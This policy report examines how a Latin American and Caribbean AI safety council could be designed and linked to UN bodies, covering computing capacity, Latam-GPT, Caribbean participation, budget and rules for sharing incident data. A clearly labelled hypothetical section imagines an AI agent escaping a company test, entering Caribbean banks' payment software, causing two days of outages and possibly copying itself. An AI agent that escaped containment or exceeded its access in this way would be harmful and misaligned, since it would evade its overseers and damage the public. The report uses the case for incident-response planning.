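Chile has come first four years in a row in an index that a Chilean centre helps to produce. That does not show the result is wrong, and ECLAC's involvement provides some protection against bias. But the total score can hide very large differences in particular resources.

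The region's computing power is concentrated in Brazil, which has almost 88% of the GPUs and 92% of the processing capacity. The other 19 countries, including Chile, share the remaining 8% of capacity. Even Brazil is far behind the richer countries that the index uses for comparison, and TeleSemana reports that Germany's capacity is 29 times as large. Argentina leads the region in computing with CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). CPUs are useful for much scientific work but poorly suited to training large AI models.

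AI training is more evenly spread. All 20 countries have master's programmes in AI and 14 have doctoral programmes. Thirteen have at least one specialised research centre, and 11 have added AI to their school curricula. These figures do not show how many specialists graduate or how many then leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

Lack of funding is the weak point in regional cooperation on AI. National AI strategies are advancing faster than their funding, according to the index covered in Corvalán's *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (2026). El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) reports that only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for carrying out their strategies. A government that has not funded its own strategy is unlikely to pay much towards a regional council.

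These numbers are a reason for a council to share the computing capacity that a few members have. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so researchers from several countries could do a lot with a small part of Brazil's capacity. Brazil would have to agree, and would reasonably ask for something in return. Brazil has not yet led the LAC Working Group, though it now chairs ECLAC's process.

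### Latam-GPT

Latam-GPT is the region's best-known attempt to pool resources for AI. CENIA led the project and launched the model in Santiago in February 2026. Universities, libraries and other institutions in several countries contributed texts so that the model's training data would cover more Latin American history, law and culture than that of models trained mainly on English material.

The developers built the model by taking Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta had released in 2024 for anyone to download, and training it further on the regional texts. This kept the cost to roughly half a million dollars, and CAF was a major funder. It also meant that the model started well behind the leading systems of 2026 and that its developers depended on Meta's decision to release Llama.

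Latam-GPT is fairly encouraging evidence about cooperation. Institutions with no treaty between them agreed to share data and finished a model on a small budget. They worked under one technical centre that could make decisions, and the LAC Working Group has no such centre. However, a library gives up very little by contributing documents, so the project does not show that governments would share scarce chips or confidential reports about an AI system that had failed.

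Most people in Latin America will probably keep using chatbots from the United States or China, so the region could get more from this work by using the same texts and specialists to test how those chatbots handle Mexican labour law or medical questions in Quechua.

### The Caribbean

Much of this cooperation is Latin American in practice. The 17 signatories in Cartagena included Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Guyana, Suriname and Curaçao (a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands), but no English-speaking islands. They promised to share good practices for building AI models in Spanish and Portuguese, which is of little use to Guyana, where the official language is English, or Suriname, where it is Dutch. The Ibero-American alliance excludes all CARICOM members by design.

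The regional index has the same gap. It added Trinidad and Tobago this year and also covers Jamaica, but none of CARICOM's other 13 full members. Its users can't tell whether Barbados or Saint Lucia has any AI researchers in government. A council that used the index to allocate training or computing power would overlook the countries the index doesn't cover.

Small states face limits that a larger budget would only partly remove. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 47,000 people, cannot reasonably be expected to staff an AI safety institute. The official who handles AI there is probably also responsible for broadband, data protection and cybersecurity. AI companies have little commercial reason to answer that official's questions. Several Caribbean states also count as high-income countries, which can shut them out of the cheapest development loans even though one hurricane can destroy a large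 part of their infrastructure.

The islands' priorities may also differ. The first roadmap's guide to using AI in disasters could have been one of its most valuable products for them, but there is no documentation of what happened to it or to some of the other products.

By contrast, Caribbean states have been unusually prominent at the UN. Saint Kitts and Nevis has an expert on the UN Panel and a co-chair of the next Global Dialogue, and Barbados hosted November's summit on AI safety. An ambassador in New York can follow AI alongside other subjects, but regional working groups need specialists who can attend technical meetings and comment on drafts.

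CARICOM could reduce that burden by sending one team to the LAC Working Group on behalf of all its members. Caribbean governments already pool scarce expertise for public health and school examinations. The team would need permission to agree to routine work without asking 15 capitals each time, and the LAC Working Group would have to provide documents in English. The Dominican Republic is well placed to arrange this because it is a Caribbean country that belongs to the Central American bloc. It holds the presidency until 2027 and could use that time to bring in neighbours that have mostly not taken part.

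## Ways to connect a Latin American and Caribbean council to global bodies

Latin America and the Caribbean has no regional AI council, and global bodies would not have to work with one if it existed. The closest body is the LAC Working Group, the region's intergovernmental group on AI ethics. In June 2026 ministers told it to coordinate with other regional and international networks, according to the OECD's summary of the *Santo Domingo Declaration*. The group may therefore seek partners, but no one is obliged to work with it.

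A council could use four channels, and governments in the region can already use two of them without one.

| Channel | What the region sends | What it receives | Rule that permits it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | Candidates and published research | Assessments that cover the region better | Resolution 79/325: governments nominate, and the Panel may consult outsiders informally | Exists for governments; no formal role for a council |
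| Global Dialogue | Joint statements and written proposals | Influence on the "common understandings" due in 2027 | Resolution 79/325: open to governments and other participants | Exists for any group that can agree on a text |
| Model testing and incident reports | Test results in regional languages, warnings | Testing methods, other countries' warnings | None yet; a council would need an agreement with the safety institutes | Proposed |
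| Seat in a future agency | Elected members and staff | Votes on standards | The agency's founding treaty | Proposed; no agency exists |

### Experts and evidence for the UN Panel

A council could not formally nominate anyone to the UN Panel, but it could agree on candidates and ask its members to put the names forward. Under a June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025), the Secretary-General would have considered nominations from member states "and other nominations". The UN General Assembly kept only nominations from member states in the version it adopted.

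The present members serve until February 2029, so the next regular selection is more than two years away. If seats were allocated in proportion to UN membership, the region would have about seven of the 40 instead of four. No rule guarantees it that many, but its governments could at least agree on candidates with complementary skills. The current four are a machine learning researcher, a data scientist, a specialist in optimisation algorithms and an expert on how people interact with computers.

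A member's nationality is also a poor guide to where that person works. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that over half the Panel's members are based in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States. One of the nine is Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, who teaches at a university in Missouri, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. She may know the Caribbean well, but she is unlikely to hear regularly from its ministries.

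Supplying evidence may matter more than supplying people. The Panel synthesises existing research, so a council would achieve more by publishing a good dataset than by writing to its members. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026) reports that fourteen countries and territories in the region have completed UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a common way to examine a country's preparedness for AI. A council could turn those national reports into one comparable set of figures.

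The council should not expect to see the Panel's drafts in return. According to UN Transcripts, Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly in June that the members strictly limit who can attend their meetings and read their documents.

### A common position at the Global Dialogue

Any group of governments can speak together at the UN if its members agree on a statement. CARICOM did so at the same June briefing, where Saint Kitts and Nevis spoke for 14 Caribbean states. The European Union and the Arab Group also made joint statements. Latin American governments made no joint statement of their own, although Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, and Brazil, Costa Rica and El Salvador each spoke for themselves.

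The 2026 schedule made it harder to form a regional position. The UN began consultations in January, according to the United Nations (2026), and accepted written suggestions until 30 April, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opens call for input*. Ministers from the region met in Santo Domingo eight weeks after that deadline and ten days before the Dialogue opened.

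The next Dialogue is in May 2027, so another June summit would be too late. Ministers would have to let the LAC Working Group agree on a text between summits. One of the new co-chairs comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis, but she has to be neutral and cannot advocate for the region.

Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation suggested regional workshops to refine the Dialogue's priorities, and regional consultations before governments negotiate a final text. A council could host a workshop in early 2027 without any new UN decision. Aneja and Gupta proposed permanent regional forums, but these would need funding that nobody has offered.

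### Testing models and reporting incidents

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had no founding members from Latin America or the Caribbean, but its mission statement recognises the importance of cultural and linguistic diversity. Researchers from the region could contribute by testing whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Guaraní or Haitian Creole.

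The EU's AI Office is a precedent for regional participation, but it has technical staff and can demand access to models. A council without testers would have little to contribute and might only be invited to observe.

Globethics' paper contains the most specific proposal for this channel. It calls for regional testbeds, with data broken down by language and gender, and for audit laboratories that would work with the network and accept one another's results. If a laboratory in Chile had tested a system for deciding welfare claims, Peru would not have to repeat the whole test, but it would still need to check how the system handled Peruvian law and languages.

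The network's founders also planned to share information about incidents. When governments agreed on the plan in Seoul in 2024, they expected institutes to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government. A council could also share incident reports, as the Call for Control requests, but the signatories did not provide a form, a deadline or an office to receive them.

The disinformation specialists planned in Santo Domingo could serve as a trial. They will need rules for passing warnings between countries, and a council could adapt those rules for other AI incidents.

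### A seat in a future agency

If negotiators copied the IAEA's Board of Governors, Latin America and the Caribbean would get at least six of 35 seats, five elected and one designated for advanced technology. That is a much larger share than the region has on the UN Panel, where it holds four of 40 seats.

States would hold those seats. Brazil, which has most of the region's computing power, would probably get the designated seat, and the other governments would compete for the rest. A council could organise a rotation so that a Caribbean state regularly had a turn, and the council's staff could brief the governments that were serving.

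The council itself could hold a seat only if the treaty admitted regional organisations, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization admits the EU. The council would also need to be a legal body able to accept obligations, which the LAC Working Group is not.

### What civil society asked for

Globethics, an international ethics organisation, prepared its position paper for the July 2026 Dialogue. It ran a regional survey, then held a webinar on 19 June that drew more than 20 organisations, according to its *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Participants met in person on 24 June in Santo Domingo, at an event co-organised with UNESCO around the ministerial summit.

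Thirty civil society and academic organisations contributed, from ten countries in the region and from international groups active there. Eighteen endorsed the final text, which is a better measure of support, though some may not have had time to approve a long document in the 12 days before the Dialogue. The endorsers include Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, and four organisations from Ecuador. The only Caribbean endorsers are three organisations from the Dominican Republic.

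Their main demands include:

- regional computing infrastructure, independent auditors, and programmes to train specialists and keep them in the region
- a binding international instrument with a monitoring body, to which states would report periodically
- ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention
- bans without exceptions on uses such as social scoring, mass biometric surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons
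- a fund for languages with little digital text, paid for partly by frontier developers
- a formal role for civil society, with the power to request an audit when there are serious risks
- a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights

Existing rules limit some of these demands. The endorsers describe the Council of Europe's convention as open to all states, but most governments in the region would need an invitation to join after it enters into force. The Global Dialogue cannot take up autonomous weapons because the General Assembly excluded military AI from the Dialogue's work.

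The endorsers prioritized harms that people already suffer, but also asked for accountability rules for frontier models and AI agents. Putting existing harms first is defensible for a region with few frontier developers, though OpenAI's July breach, which happened within weeks of the paper, made the need for those rules more urgent.

They wanted new projects to build on ECLAC's digital agenda, and did not ask for a regional council. They proposed a follow-up mechanism, led by civil society and universities working with governments, that would publish indicators and report to the Dialogue and the ministerial summits. The mechanism would be fairly cheap, and it could provide the public record of progress that the region's first AI roadmap lacks.

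### A hypothetical case: payments fail in three Caribbean states

*This case is hypothetical.* An AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and gets into software that banks in Barbados, Jamaica and Saint Lucia use to clear payments. Card payments and transfers fail for two days. At first nobody in the three countries knows that an AI agent is responsible.

At present, the banks would tell their central banks. Saint Lucia shares its central bank with seven other Caribbean governments, so some neighbours would hear quickly. The Organization of American States runs CSIRTAmericas, a network of government cyber response teams that could circulate a technical warning.

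The company would have the missing information. No international rule would require it to warn the three governments, even if its staff had noticed the escape. If the model was on sale in Europe, the company might have to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Office would have no duty to tell Barbados.

Each central bank could demand records from the payment companies it licenses. Prosecutors would normally have to request the developer's records through the US government, using a process called mutual legal assistance that often takes months. Neither the UN Panel nor the Global Dialogue can demand them.

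Nobody would have the job of advising the three governments about the agent. Ressa said in June that the Panel's members had discussed a brief on AI in areas including financial markets, but a brief would come far too late for this emergency. The governments could ask a foreign safety institute for help, but it would be free to refuse.

A council could change this in different ways, depending on which existing regional body it resembled. It could act as a *joint inspector*, like the nuclear agency of Argentina and Brazil, and gather evidence alongside a global agency. It could act as a *regional office*, like the Pan American Health Organization, and pass on warnings and send help. Or it could act as a *peer reviewer*, like the region's anti-money-laundering groups, and check how well its members had prepared.

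| | Present arrangements | Joint inspector | Regional office | Peer reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | Central banks, and perhaps cyber response teams | The council and a global agency | A duty officer, who alerts all members and the global body | Central banks and a national contact whose readiness reviewers have checked |
| Who can demand the developer's records? | US authorities | The global agency, if the United States accepts inspections | US authorities, after a request from the council or global body | US authorities |
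| Who advises? | Nobody has the task | Inspectors from both bodies | Council staff, with outside experts | Reviewers, before the incident and months after it |
| What must exist first? | Nothing new | A treaty, a global agency and American consent | A staffed office, and ideally a global partner | A common standard and willing assessors |

The joint inspector is the most powerful design in theory but would help least at present, because the developer in this case is outside the region. A council's inspectors could collect computer records from banks in Bridgetown, Kingston and Castries, but they would have only half the evidence unless a global agency could examine the developer.

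A regional office would do the most good in the first few hours, when its duty officer could see that three separate reports described the same failure and warn other members to disconnect the software. Reporting deadlines would have to be much shorter than the three days countries have for disease outbreaks, because payments in this case would be working again by then.

Peer review would be most useful before the incident. Reviewers might find that a country had no contact person available at night, or that its banks' contracts did not require software suppliers to keep records and hand them over after a failure. Central banks could then require banks to add these clauses to their contracts. The clauses would not bind a developer with no contract in the region, but they would at least preserve evidence of what the agent had done.

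The council itself could not compel the American company to answer under any of these designs. But it could send one well-documented request instead of three incomplete ones, and the company or the US government would probably take that more seriously.

### Governments that vote differently

Governments in the region disagree about how far the UN should be involved in AI. Paraguay voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. At the same meeting, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, which includes Paraguay, and called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2026).

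No government from the region was on the Call for Control's launch list, but some have acknowledged the danger. Chile and Mexico signed a ministerial statement in Seoul in 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons. Barbados hosted the UN's summit on AI safety this November. Some governments may be missing from the launch list because they dislike the idea of a new institution, and others may not have had time to consider the text.

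A council that needed unanimity could say very little about frontier regulation. Argentina and Paraguay had already refused to join the Ibero-American AI alliance in November. But a government that opposes regulation can still want to know when its banks' software is unsafe. A workable rule would require consensus only for statements on behalf of the whole region, let smaller groups start projects, and let staff send technical warnings without a vote.

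### Dependence on foreign technology

American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to ITU figures cited by the Center on International Cooperation. The same source lists no such centres in South America, which suggests it leaves out smaller clusters such as those in Brazil. Adriana Baravalle of Argentina's Universidad Austral said at Globethics' June webinar that countries without sovereignty over their data and infrastructure "remain in a subordinate position".

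This dependence could discourage governments from reporting incidents. A ministry that runs its services on one company's cloud may not want to accuse that company in public, especially while renegotiating its contract. A council could publish a warning about the incident in its own name, without identifying the country that reported it.

The council could also negotiate with AI suppliers for several governments at once, as the Pan American Health Organization does for vaccines. Lower prices would help, but a promise to report failures to every customer within hours might be more valuable. Large suppliers would have less reason to agree to such terms if Brazil and Mexico bought separately.

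### Overlap, money and the Caribbean

Camelli and de Mooij put the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025 and warned that overlapping standards especially burden states with limited capacity. Their solution at the global level was to map the existing bodies before deciding how to coordinate them. Such mapping would be a sensible first job for a regional council too.

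A council could easily duplicate work already under way in the Caribbean. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union has convened an AI task force, whose interim report of December 2025 outlines a regional policy framework. Its members recommended a "resilience hub" that would coordinate datasets, simulations and training with universities and the region's disaster agency. A council could treat the task force as its Caribbean branch instead of setting up a rival group.

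The council would also need to bring in the islands that have stayed outside the ministerial process. The OECD names only four Caribbean participants in its summary of the 2024 Montevideo summit: Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica. CARICOM's members agreed on a joint statement in June, which makes a shared CARICOM team more realistic.

Funding is less promising, because the UN set aside no new money from its regular budget for the Global Dialogue and is unlikely to pay for a regional body connected to it. The General Assembly wants donors' contributions to the Panel and Dialogue to be public, and a council that accepted money from governments or AI companies should disclose it too.

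### The case against a council

The region already has many organisations that hold meetings about AI. Brazil, Chile or Uruguay could set up a national safety institute and try to join the international network directly, as Kenya did. Central banks and cyber response teams know how to handle payment failures. A council would take specialists away from those agencies, and there is little reason to expect that the council would use them well, because the results of the first regional roadmap are poorly documented.

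This is a strong argument against another political forum, but a weaker one against a small technical service. Most of the region's 33 states will never have a full national AI safety institute, and one shared team could help all of them. A cyber response team in Saint Lucia, for example, can disconnect infected software, but it may have nobody who can work out what an AI agent was trying to do or whether it has left copies of itself elsewhere.

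Brazil might be hard to persuade to join, because it would contribute much of the computing power and could manage without the council, while the smallest states would get most of the help. In return, Brazil would gain test results from other countries, early warnings and more support for its positions at the UN. It might also want to host the testing laboratory. If Brazil still declined, CARICOM and a few willing Latin American governments could start without it and rent computing power, but they would then depend more on foreign suppliers.

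### The minimum a council would need

A council could start as a unit of the LAC Working Group under a memorandum of understanding, which would avoid creating another body. Its mandate should cover passing on incident warnings, running shared tests, and preparing evidence and draft positions for the UN. The memorandum should also specify when staff may act without asking ministers.

The secretariat would need a host that could employ people and sign agreements. ECLAC is a reasonable choice because all 33 states belong to it. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and one person works about 40. Adding three testers, a lawyer and a director would bring the staff to ten.

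A rough **budget** would be $1.5 million a year, about three times the cost of building Latam-GPT. This assumes ten posts at $100,000 each, plus $500,000 for computing, translation and travel. An equal split would be roughly $45,000 per state, though small islands should pay much less than Brazil or Mexico. No contributor should provide more than a quarter, so that the council could survive if any one of them left. Sharing night duty with an existing cyber response team would reduce the cost.

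**Data-sharing rules** may be the hardest part to negotiate. Members would need to agree on what counts as an AI incident and send a first warning within hours, even if unsure of the cause. The warning could go to every member at once, while the names of banks and customers stayed with the reporting country unless it agreed to release them. Cyber response teams already use a colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, to show how widely others may share information, and a council could do the same.

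The rules should also say what the council may pass to foreign safety institutes, and require it to publish a yearly summary that leaves out confidential details. The UN Panel could then cite the summary as evidence. Members should promise not to cut payment links with a country just for reporting a problem, so that no country suffers for its openness, as Mexico did in 2009.
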